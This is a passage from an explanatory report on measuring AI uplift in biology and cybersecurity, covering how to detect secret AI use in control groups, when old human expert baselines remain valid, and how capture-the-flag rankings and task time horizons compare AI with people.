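Browser logs that record full addresses rarely flag AI use by mistake, but they cover only the study's own devices. Screen recordings also capture AI summaries in search results, although they can't show whether the participant read them. Watching every recording takes a lot of time, but a random sample is usually enough. If reviewers watch 100 randomly chosen control sessions and see no AI, they can be 95% confident that AI appeared on screen in fewer than about 3% of all control sessions.

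Sampling works less well for identifying individuals. If reviewers watch a tenth of the recordings, someone who used AI in ten sessions has a 35% chance of escaping notice, and someone who used it once has a 90% chance.

Text detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a passage, make both kinds of error. Write s for the share of AI-written answers that a detector catches and e for the share of human answers that it wrongly flags. If a share c of answers involved AI, the detector flags s × c + e × (1 − c) of them. Calling that flagged share f and solving for c gives:

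c = (f − e) / (s − e)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI answers, wrongly flags 5% of human ones, and flags 14% of the control group's answers. The estimated share of AI answers in the control group is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%. If the detector actually flags 10% of human answers, the estimate drops to just under 6%. Researchers therefore need to measure the error rates on their own tasks, by running the detector on answers that people wrote under supervision and on answers known to come from a model. Error rates that the detector's maker measured on school essays may not apply to laboratory plans.

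In the first of these cases, almost a third of the flagged answers are honest work. Researchers can still use the detector to estimate how common AI use was, but excluding everyone it flags would remove honest participants and bring back the bias of a per-protocol estimate. Detectors also miss people who rewrite a chatbot's answer in their own words, and they don't work when the task produces something other than text, such as a dish of cells.

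Surveys can detect AI use that no device recorded, but only if people are willing to admit it. Anonymity helps, but it prevents researchers from linking an admission to a person's results. Randomised response offers stronger protection. Each participant privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether that person used AI. If 60% of the group answer "yes", about 50 points come from people whose coin landed heads and the remaining 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20% of the group used AI. The method needs large samples. With 76 controls, the margin of error on that 20% would be about 22 percentage points either way.

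Comparing two imperfect methods of detecting AI use can help estimate how many users both missed. Suppose logs identify ten AI users, a confidential survey identifies eight, and four people appear in both. The survey found four of the ten people in the logs, or 40%, so if it found 40% of all users, there were 8 / 0.4 = 20. This assumes that the two methods miss people independently. Someone careful enough to avoid the logs by using a personal phone is probably also less likely to admit it in a survey, so the true number may well be above 20.

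Researchers can also estimate the effect of contamination directly by supervising a random part of the control group much more closely. If the closely supervised controls succeed 10% of the time and the others 19%, the nine-point gap is an estimate of how much secret AI use raised the success rate, and nobody has to identify the users. Close supervision might also affect performance by making people nervous or more diligent. Researchers could check for this by comparing the two groups on a version of the task where AI doesn't help.

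### Bounds when nobody knows

When these methods don't produce a usable figure, researchers can still report a range. If AI helps people and dilution is the only problem, the true uplift is at least the observed difference, apart from sampling error. It is at most the treatment group's success rate, because the unaided rate can't be below zero. In the example, the true uplift is between 21 and 40 points.

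The same reasoning puts an upper limit on contamination. On the virology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the controls' average score was 18% of the LLM group's (0.051 / 0.277). Even if people without AI would have scored zero, at most 18% of the controls can have had the full benefit of the LLMs.

Evidence from logs or surveys narrows the range. If it suggests that between 10% and 30% of controls used AI, the estimate in the example rises from 21 points to between 23 and 30. Adding the sampling error of a trial with 100 people per group widens the range to between about 10 and 48 points. Most of the uncertainty then comes from the size of the trial, so recruiting more people would reduce it more than detecting AI use more accurately.

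A decision about safeguards may only require knowing how much contamination would change the answer. If a developer's threshold is 15 points and the trial finds 10, the true uplift reaches the threshold when 1 − c = 10 / 15, meaning a third of the controls had the full benefit of AI. That is hard to believe in a supervised laboratory but may be plausible in an unsupervised online study. The developer should do the same calculation with the top of the confidence interval. If that is 14 points, contamination of only 7% would bring it up to the threshold.

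## Deciding whether an earlier human baseline can still be used

Corrections for contamination assume a control group that worked at the same time as the people with AI. Many published comparisons use an old human baseline instead, because retesting experts for every model release would be slow and expensive. Someone then has to judge whether today's experts would still score about the same.

### The virologists behind the best-known score

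The most prominent expert score in this field comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A respondent gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that 36 experts scored 22.1% on average. Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the experts answered questions in their own branches of virology and had internet access. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and worked without LLMs. SecureBio released the test in April 2025, so the experts must have answered before then.

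All-or-nothing scoring helps explain why experts scored so low. If an expert judges each of a question's six statements correctly 78% of the time, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting all six right is 0.78⁶, or about 22%. At 75% per statement the score falls to 18%, and at 91% it rises to 57%, slightly above the 55.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol reached in July 2026. Small changes in skill therefore change the score a lot, which is a problem for a baseline that people want to reuse for years.

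Luca Righetti writes in the METR essay on the laboratory trial that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the virologists, or 34 of 36, on questions in their own specialties. Even if those 36 were a random sample of virologists, the true share that o3 would beat could be from about 82% to 98%. In April 2026, SecureBio placed GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile" with a score of 52.0%, meaning it beat every expert who had taken the test. If those were still the original 36, up to 8% of virologists could be better than the model even though none in the sample were.

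SecureBio also notes that experts often answered only some of the questions. On World Class Biology, a harder test, the one expert who beat GPT-5.5 had answered only two. When experts answer few questions, luck makes their scores differ more than their abilities do. An expert who would get 22% right on average has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least five of 15 questions (33%) right. So even if all 36 virologists were equally good, the top fifth might score around 33% by luck. OpenAI's threshold for the virologists' test is 31%, its estimate of the 80th-percentile expert's score. Some of the gap between 22% and 31% may therefore be noise, in which case a model could match a genuinely strong expert without reaching the threshold.

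Time limits also differ between studies. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues outscored these experts with the help of LLMs, but they could spend up to 90 minutes on each task, at least three times as long as the experts had.

### Human scores in later system cards

Developers describe a new model's tests in a document called a system card, and the same human scores reappear from card to card, sometimes under different labels. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) gave the average human score on 350 of SecureBio's virology questions as 40%. The July 2026 card also describes 350 virology questions from SecureBio, but gives an expert average of 22.1%. Only the later card explains the all-or-nothing rule, so the most likely reason for the difference is a change in scoring. Comparing the 2026 model's 55.5% with the 2025 human average of 40% would therefore probably mean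 comparing results from two marking schemes.

Another set of questions asks people to find errors in published laboratory protocols. OpenAI tested 19 scientists with doctorates on it and reported the same human score, 54%, in 2025 and 2026, but called it the "consensus" of the experts in 2025 and the score of the 80th-percentile expert in 2026. A consensus score takes the experts' most common answer to each question, so it pools what they know. The two measures could give the same result, but on a third test, which covers tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people seldom write down), the consensus scored 80% and the 80th-percentile expert scored 63%. In July 2025 every model that OpenAI tested on tacit knowledge scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so whether the models had passed the experts depended on which measure was used.

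The 80% figure is older still. OpenAI was already using it in its card for the o1 model, released in December 2024, along with a median expert score of 57%. The 80% figure was still the threshold nineteen months later. In its 2025 and 2026 descriptions of the tests, OpenAI does not say when any of these human scores were collected.

The table compares the four human scores that OpenAI used in July 2026 with the best result from the GPT-5.6 family. The last column shows the proportional change in the human score that would reverse the conclusion.

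| Test | Human score used as threshold | Experts | Best GPT-5.6 score | Change that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 36 | 55.5% | Rise of 79% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 19 | 43.5% | Fall of 19% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Not stated | 84.1% | Rise of 5% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 12 | 48.0% | Rise of 32% |

The age of the virology baseline hardly matters, because virologists working without AI are very unlikely to have become 79% better since 2025. The second and third rows are much less reliable. The last row depends on only 12 people, and there is a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that all 12 people in a random sample would fall below the true 80th percentile.

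The tacit-knowledge result is also fragile because OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer as correct, to avoid underestimating what the model knows. That choice alone raised the earlier GPT-5.4's score from 65% to 83.8%, from well below the experts' consensus to above it. The precaution is sensible in a safety test, but the human experts got no such allowance. In September 2026, OpenAI attributed much of the apparent jump in GPT-6 Astra's scores on some tests to more frequent refusals. It also said that two of the four tests might no longer distinguish between models and that it was considering retiring them. Retiring a test is often better than collecting a new baseline, since re-testing experts wastes money if no plausible result would change the decision.

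In Anthropic's 2025 acquisition trial, the thresholds were multiples of a human score. Ho and Berg report that the internet-only baseline was 25% and that "significant additional risk" began at five times that, or 125%. They couldn't tell whether scores above 100% were possible. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have crossed the threshold. Under that cap, the highest possible ratio is 1 divided by the baseline, so it falls as the control group improves. It is 4 with a baseline of 25% but 2.5 with a baseline of 40%, which is less than the 2.53 that participants with Claude Opus 4 achieved. A developer that updates its baseline must therefore also reconsider any threshold expressed as a ratio.

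In addition to automated tests, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biology scenario. New trials avoid the problem of outdated baseline scores if their control participants are also new.

### Leaks, turnover and the spread of AI

An old human score can go out of date because the questions leak. Once answers are online, a model may have seen them in training or may look them up. In 2025, OpenAI found that o3's score of 43% on the published-protocol questions fell after it removed more of this contamination. Leaked answers raise the model's score but leave the old human score unchanged, so the model appears to gain on the experts even if it hasn't become more capable. Testing new experts might not help, because they can search for the answers too. OpenAI wrote its test on unpublished protocols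 partly for this reason. It asked scientists for procedures they had used themselves and told them to alter several steps of any that came from a publication.

The makeup of the tested group also changes, slowly for established experts and much faster for novices. If 5% of virologists leave the field each year and their replacements score five points lower without AI, the average falls by only about one point in five years. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, however, 81% of the participants were undergraduates. A 2030 trial that recruited undergraduates in the same way would include almost nobody who was at university in 2025. An 18-year-old starting a degree in 2030 would have been about ten when ChatGPT appeared.

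Many experts now use AI themselves. The academic publisher Wiley found in a 2025 survey that 84% of researchers used AI in their work, up from 57% the year before. Elsevier, another publisher, put the figure at 58% in 2025, up from 37%. The surveys sampled different people and asked different questions, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but both found an increase of more than 20 points in a year. Use has probably grown since. The figures include people who use a chatbot only to polish their English, which wouldn't affect how well they troubleshoot an experiment.

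AI adoption doesn't by itself make the 2025 baseline wrong, since the virologists weren't allowed to use LLMs. But experts normally worked without AI in 2023, and many no longer do, so a score from experts without AI is less representative of how experts perform than it would have been then. Reusing the old score is convenient because researchers don't have to find experts willing to work without AI, and that convenience is a reason to be suspicious of the decision to reuse it.

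### Whether people get worse or better without AI

The harder question is how regular AI use affects people's unaided skill. The most striking evidence of a loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. In the three months before the centres introduced the system, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4%.

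The 6-point drop has a confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the study was not randomised. The patients differed before and after, and the doctors may have been busier or sent particular kinds of patients for examinations with AI. The study is good evidence that experienced professionals' unaided performance can fall within months, but weak evidence of how much of the fall AI caused.

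A change of that size would matter for some of the scores in the table. The detection rate fell by 21% of its original value. If scientists had lost the same proportion of their skill at finding errors in protocols, the 54% threshold would now be about 43%. GPT-5.6 Sol, with 43.5%, would be just above it, which would reverse a published conclusion. However, the two skills are very different, and there is no particular reason to expect the same loss in both.

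Randomised studies have found that using AI can either harm or improve learning. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary chatbot improved performance on maths practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. Benjamin Lira and colleagues found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool wrote better ones in a later test without it, apparently because they had learned from good examples. The Khanmigo trials by Oreopoulos and Low found small gains in test scores over a whole school year, so the benefit can last.

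How people use the tool seems to matter more than whether they use it. But most of this evidence concerns students learning basic skills, and virologists troubleshooting an experiment may differ. We can't predict from these studies whether the average expert's unaided score has risen or fallen since 2025. Adjusting an old baseline by a fixed percentage is therefore a guess, and it would be better to give a range that includes both increases and decreases.

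### What medicine requires of a historical control

Medical researchers have faced a similar temptation for decades, because they can avoid recruiting a control group by comparing patients on a new treatment with patients from an earlier study. This comparison can badly mislead. In 1982, Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith examined treatments that researchers had tested both against historical controls and in randomised trials. The new treatment came out better in 79% of the trials with historical controls but only 20% of the randomised trials, largely because patients in the historical control groups had fared worse than those in the randomised control groups.

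The statistician Stuart Pocock set out six conditions in 1976 for using a historical control. The control participants in Active Site's 2025 laboratory trial are an obvious reference group for later trials. The table applies Pocock's conditions to a hypothetical 2027 trial that reuses this control group.

| Pocock's condition | Would the 2025 controls meet it in 2027? |
|---|---|
| Same, precisely defined control treatment | Partly. Researchers can block AI again, but the rest of the internet has changed. |
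| Recent study with the same entry rules | Yes on paper. The same rules would admit people with more AI experience. |
| Same method of assessing results | Yes, if the new trial keeps the tasks and success criteria. |
| Similar participants | Researchers can check education and biology experience, but not what AI use has done to unaided skill. |
| Same organisation and largely the same researchers | Only if Active Site runs the new trial. |
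| No other reason to expect a different result | No. Two more years of AI use is such a reason. |

Finding similar participants is harder than applying the same entry rules. Half of the 2025 group studied biological sciences, and 84% scored 10 or less out of 30 on a survey of biology experience. A new group could match both figures and still differ in ability. Among the controls, each additional standard deviation in nonverbal reasoning was associated with 1.95 times the odds of completing the cell-culture task. If a later trial recruited at a more selective university and its participants averaged half a standard deviation higher in nonverbal reasoning, the expected success rate without AI would rise from 55% to about 63%.

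In the trial's main outcome, 5 of the 76 controls (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 14%. If 80 novices used a new model in 2027 and 16 of them (20%) succeeded, uplift against the 2025 figure would be 13 points and the ratio of success rates would be 3. The ratio would be only 1.4 if the true rate in 2025 was 14%, and nearly 7 if it was 3%. Allowing for sampling error in both groups, the interval for the 13-point difference runs from 3 to 24 points, which looks like a clear positive result.

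That interval assumes that nothing changed between 2025 and 2027. Pocock suggested treating the shift between old and new controls as a random quantity with a standard deviation of its own. Call it d. The uncertainty about today's control rate then has two parts:

variance = p0 × (1 − p0) / n + d²

Here p0 is the old success rate and n is the number of old controls. If d is 5 percentage points, the interval for uplift widens to between −1 and 28 points and now includes zero. The 76 old controls then give about as much precision as 19 new ones. More old data would barely help, because d² doesn't shrink as n grows. Even a thousand controls from 2025 would give less precision than 25 recruited now.

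The 5 points are an assumption, and the whole result depends on them. A good estimate of d would need several control groups doing the same tasks in different years, and biology has almost no such series. Until more exist, researchers should show the result for several values of d. In this example, the interval reaches zero when d is a little over 4 points, and readers can decide whether a shift of that size is plausible.

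Recruiting 80 new controls would avoid the problem, but it could cost about $1 million at the 2025 trial's average cost per participant. That makes reusing the old group appealing, but a trial whose results don't rule out zero uplift may have to be run again, which would reduce the saving.

### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Intelligence tests are a more encouraging precedent. Publishers set the average score at 100 by testing a large sample, and the sample goes out of date. James Flynn showed in the 1980s that Americans had been gaining about three points a decade, so a person who took a test whose norms were 20 years old would score about six points too high. The trend can also reverse, as it did in Norway among men born after the mid-1970s. Publishers therefore test a new sample periodically, and they commonly give the old and new versions to some of the same people to see how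 the scores correspond.

AI researchers could use the last step too. If they replace a leaked question set, they should have the same experts take both versions. If the experts score 22% on the old questions and 30% on the new ones, the eight-point difference reflects easier questions, since the experts are the same. Without this comparison, researchers can't interpret a model's fall from 55% on the old test to 50% on the new one.

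Resetting the average to 100 hides the change from anyone who sees only the new scores. A risk threshold that moves with each new sample of experts would have the same flaw as comparing each model with the previous one. If experts' unaided skill declined by a fifth, a model could pass "expert level" without improving. Developers should therefore publish the new baseline beside the old one and say which one the threshold uses.

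Researchers can sometimes check an old baseline by retesting a small sample on the same tasks instead of running a full new study, but they need to choose an outcome that can show a change. If the success rate is still 6.6%, a retest with 20 novices has a 26% chance of producing no successes at all. The cell-culture task, which 55% of controls completed, is only somewhat more informative. If the true rate had fallen to 40%, a comparison of 20 new controls with the 76 old ones would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. A retest with no significant change is therefore weak support for reusing the old group.

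Expert question tests are somewhat better suited to retesting, because each person answers many questions. The spread of scores among the 36 virologists suggests a standard deviation of about 11 points. With 12 new virologists, researchers could estimate the change in the average to within about 7 points either way, which is a third of the baseline. With 36, the margin would be about 5 points. Inviting some of the original experts back would make the comparison more precise, but they might remember the questions, and their scores wouldn't show how newcomers to the field differ.

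Dating every baseline takes almost no effort. A useful description of a baseline would give the months when people took the test, the version of the questions, the scoring rule, the time limit, how many questions each person answered, and whether anyone checked that participants followed the rule against using AI. The confusion over the 40% and 22.1% figures shows why the scoring rule should be included. When a developer copies a baseline from someone else, it should give the date of the original data, since the date of the card makes an old score look new.

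Researchers should also test experts both with and without AI. The unaided score helps show what the technology adds, while the aided score reflects how a growing share of experts work. Suppose virologists average 22% alone and 45% with a chatbot, and a new model scores 55% by itself. The model would be 33 points ahead of unaided experts and 10 points ahead of aided ones. Aided experts might not beat the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with LLMs averaged 25% on a molecular biology test on which the best LLM alone scored 49%, because people didn't always ask for or accept the model's best answer. Experts should be better at spotting wrong answers, but they may also be more likely to overrule correct ones.

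### Checking new models against old transcripts

Studying an old trial's records is a cheaper way to update it. The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit from LLMs, and some readers concluded that novices lacked manual skills that no chatbot can teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND tested this explanation by using the trial's data, participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks to reconstruct what participants had done.

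They concentrated on a task in which participants had to choose DNA fragments from a supplied collection, pick a method of joining them, and then do the laboratory work. Of the 77 people with LLMs, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people produced the right result. On those figures, 79% of the 56 people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory.

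The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used an incorrect combination and four more chose the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate for the lab work was 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. Much of the failure came from planning, before the lab work began, where a better model could have helped. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models performed much worse with badly written prompts.

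Better advice might have raised the success rate from 16% to roughly 32%. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 participants would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate may be too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 were probably more capable than the others. It may also be too low, because a better model might have helped some of the remaining 17 people get as far as requesting materials.

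Checking new models this way is fast and uses questions that real novices asked. It can establish whether a particular error has gone away, and if it has, the 2025 result for people with LLMs is out of date. But it can't show what novices would do with the better advice. Once one answer changes, the rest of the conversation changes too, so the old transcript doesn't contain what the novice would ask next. People may also ignore good advice or carry it out badly, and 17 of the 29 participants with a workable plan still failed.

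It also doesn't update the control group's success rate, which matters just as much to uplift. In 2025, completing this task was the only one of 22 monitored steps at which the LLM group was not ahead of the controls. The same recount of the controls' notebooks would show whether they too had failed mainly by choosing the wrong fragments. If so, better search tools could have raised their success rate as well. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any LLM, and its videos have presumably improved since.

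Checking transcripts is therefore most useful for deciding when to run another trial. If new models repeat the old mistakes, the 2025 result may still be a fair guide and researchers can wait. If new models no longer make those mistakes, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, a new trial is likely to produce a different result, and it will need its own controls.

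## Human comparisons in cyber studies

Cybersecurity researchers compare AI with people in three main ways. They run trials with a control group, enter AI systems in hacking competitions against human teams, and time professionals on tasks to measure the length of task an AI can complete, in human working time. Trial results go out of date when better tools appear. Competition rankings no longer compare AI with unaided people if the human teams use AI too, and the recorded task times become outdated when professionals get faster.

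### Trials with a control group

In 2024 Meta tested whether its model Llama 3 405B helped people carry out simulated attacks. The participants were 31 offensive security experts and 31 technical employees without that experience (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). Each person tried one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different one using both the internet and Llama. Meta recorded which of three phases each person completed and how long each phase took. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither experts nor novices gained significantly from the model.

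Meta had no separate control group and compared each person's second attempt with their first. This makes good use of 62 people, but the measured effect of Llama also includes the effects of practice, tiredness and any difference in difficulty between the two challenges. Another 23 volunteers had a session scheduled but didn't complete both stages, and they may have differed from those who did.

In a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), RAND randomised 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked through three chains of challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish.

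On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, but the groups were small. If the trial had about 40 people for each combination of skill and AI access, and success rates were near one half, the margin of error on a difference would be about 22 points, so a real 18-point gain could fail to reach significance.

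Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have given up, this figure understates how much time AI saved a typical novice.

Aguirre and colleagues describe the control groups as having no AI access. In a cyber trial, "no AI access" has to cover more than chatbots, because many code editors now include an assistant that suggests code as people type. A technical participant may not think of this assistant as AI. Controls who keep it are using AI, but taking it away may make them perform worse than they would have before they had one. Researchers should therefore list the editor, search engine and security tools that controls could use.

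The trial's results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, using models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts with no meaningful cyber knowledge. The human participants had eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. RAND published this follow-up four weeks after the trial.

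The follow-up had no novice participants, so it doesn't estimate uplift. Sperisen and colleagues ran the agents themselves and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That inference seems fairly safe, because the agent performs most of the task, whereas a biology novice has to carry out a chatbot's advice by hand.

Agents this capable can also make it impossible to measure what a new model adds. If the control group uses an older agent that already completes every chain, the uplift is zero however good the new model is, so researchers need harder tasks.

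Some studies have no control group and instead compare participants with other people's records. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one novice who used an AI framework. On one challenge the novice took 7 hours, compared with an average of 3 hours for other beginners, partly because the framework could not use a debugging tool correctly. A comparison like this can show where an AI tool fails to help a learner, but one person's times can't show how much AI helps novices in general.

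### What a competition ranking means

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, teams solve security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text called flags, which they submit for points. Competitions can supply thousands of human results at little cost, and Anthropic says it enters its models in them partly because competitions offer "meaningful baselines".

Palisade Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, organised AI tracks at two competitions in March 2025. In the smaller one, the best AI agent came 20th. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports this as the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, or the top 13% of the 158 that solved anything. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the agent's developers, gives its rank as 6th, its position when they paused it after three hours.

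The larger competition had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams, of which 3,994 solved at least one. The table shows what share of each field the four AI agents beat.

| Agent | Challenges solved | Rank | Registered teams beaten | Teams beaten among those that solved any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 20 | 859 | 89% | 78% |
| Palisade Claude Code | 5 | 2,496 | 69% | 38% |
| Palisade Aider | 3 | 2,953 | 64% | 26% |
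| Palisade React&Plan | 2 | 3,199 | 61% | 20% |

Petrov and Volkov conclude that the best AI outperformed 90% of humans. But a team needed only one flag to beat half the teams, and an agent that solved 2 of 62 challenges would have outperformed 61% of them. The last column is more informative, though even the teams counted there included casual players.

The ratio of AI to human solve rates depends on which teams are counted. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest between 120 teams with AI agents and 958 teams that it classed as human-only. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* gives average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of 1.7, but counts only teams that completed at least one challenge. More than half of the human teams and about a quarter of the AI teams completed none, and including these teams raises the ratio to about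 2.7.

The company's headline figure is 3.2 because the company calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that few people solve. If AI teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 5% of the time, and human teams manage 20% and 1%, the ratios are 2 and 5 and their average is 3.5, while the ratio of the average solve rates is 2.1.

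Teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and people oversaw the agents on the AI teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the advantage in solve rate fell to 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32.

### First-solve times

Some researchers measure a challenge's difficulty by how long the first team took to solve it. Cybench, a widely used test set for AI models, takes 40 challenges from past competitions. Their first-solve times range from 2 minutes to 25 hours, according to *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025).

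A first-solve time is the fastest team's time, so it depends on how many teams enter. If each team has a 1% chance of solving a challenge within half an hour, the chance that at least one does is about 40% with 50 teams and 98% with 400. Teams also have several members, who may work on other challenges first or divide up the work.

First-solve times are very sensitive to AI use because the fastest team alone sets them. If 1% of the teams in a competition use a fast agent, one of them will probably set the first-solve time for every challenge the agent can solve, whereas a control group's average hardly changes if 1% of its members secretly use AI.

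That seems to have happened at picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs mainly for students. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that the median first-solve time on hard challenges was between 40 and 340 minutes each year from 2021 to 2025, then fell to 5 minutes in 2026. The share of the field solving a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to over 18%, and the top 50 teams all finished with a perfect score.

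Kearns and colleagues didn't observe which tools people used, but they argue that AI is the most plausible cause because the challenges were about as difficult as before and they found none of the usual signs of leaked answers. Half of the hard challenges were solved within about five minutes of the start, and it's hard to think of another good explanation for that.

### When the human teams use AI

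Other competitions show a similar pattern. In Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark for professional teams, 17 of the top 25 had a designated AI agent account, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). That count might not include players who only asked a chatbot for help. The median solve came 13.8 hours into the event, down from about 26 hours in 2024. Hack The Box doesn't attribute the change to AI, and ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026) lists better preparation and reusable tools among the other possible causes.

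Contest winners sometimes advertise their use of AI. The security company AUTOCRYPT (2026) announced that its researchers had beaten 82 other teams in a car-hacking contest that August by directing several AI agents at once. In *ritsec 2026*, the competition organiser sylvie (2026) recalls that players commonly believed nobody could place well in one major qualifier without some use of AI.

Bans on AI are hard to enforce in online competitions. *We Had to Ban 65 Teams to Get a Top 10 Leaderboard* (camel4, 2026), written by an organiser, describes what happened when Brigham Young University's 2026 competition prohibited AI. The organisers banned the first 21 teams in the standings before they reached one they considered clean. The 65 bans also cover other cheating, such as sharing flags and using extra accounts, so they don't measure AI use alone. In most cases only one member of the team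 had broken the rules.

This changes what "better than 90% of teams" means. Suppose an AI system comes 101st out of 1,000 teams in 2025. A year later, 200 of the teams it beat have started using agents and now finish ahead of it, so the unchanged system comes 301st and beats only 70% of teams. If a new model then comes 101st, it has had to overtake 200 teams with AI, but it also beats 90% of teams, so comparing the two 90% figures would show no progress.

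A percentile from an open competition in 2026 therefore compares AI with an unknown mixture of people and other AI. It may still help a company see how its product performs against current competitors, but it can't show how the model compares with unaided people. OtterSec's *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026) argues that many scoreboards increasingly measure how much a team spends on AI.

Supervised events offer a better unaided baseline. The final of LakeCTF, a competition run by the Swiss university EPFL, brought ten teams together for eight hours under a strict ban on AI. But with ten teams, each place in the ranking is worth ten percentage points. The finalists may also be unrepresentative. Kabir points out in *the ctf scene is dead* that teams usually reach elite finals through easier qualifiers, and that agents may keep skilled people from getting through them.

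UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in a regular division and an "Old Fashioned" one for people who preferred the traditional, human-centred format. The shared challenges make the divisions easier to compare, although teams chose which one to enter.

### From professional times to time horizons

A time horizon describes an AI system by the length of the tasks it can complete. As Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains, researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance reaches a chosen level, often 50%. A common form of the curve is:

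chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time people need for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds at half of 2-hour tasks, 20% of 8-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its horizon is therefore 2 hours at 50% reliability and half an hour at 80%.

The estimated horizon depends heavily on whose times the researchers use. Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour from the larger of the March 2025 competitions, using the median time from when a participant first opened a challenge to when they submitted the flag. Peters, in *extending cyber task horizons* (2025), reports that a June 2025 study put the best models at only 6 minutes. That study used the fastest team's time (the first-solve time) for Cybench tasks and AI-assisted estimates for many others. The two studies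 also tested different systems in different ways, but Peters accepted that using the fastest team's times could be a significant reason for such short horizons.

Later studies have involved more professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a Lyptus Research study with ten security experts and 291 tasks. The best models tested in early 2026 had a 50% horizon of about 3 hours, and horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Many tasks still lack a measured human completion time. *Think Fast* (2026) reuses one set of 127 very short tasks from the study, and only 36 of them have measured human times.

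Long tasks are the hardest to time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks last eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. METR has had a similar shortage in software. The tasks behind its original time horizon mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its *february 2026 progress report* (2026). Timing ten professionals on one 12-hour task takes 120 paid hours, or $18,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Some of them may also refuse to do it without AI, as METR's developers did.

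More timings won't remove all the uncertainty, because professionals vary so much. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), participants tested the same real network, and each found between 3 and 13 valid vulnerabilities. How long they actively worked was not related to how well they did.

AISI doesn't say whether its experts could use AI while they were timed. *BRIDGE* (2026) asks a language model to estimate how long humans would take on Cybench tasks and tells it to assume "standard security tools", listing three conventional programs followed by "etc." Few people would have counted an AI agent as a standard tool in 2023, but many would now.

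### One model with two horizons

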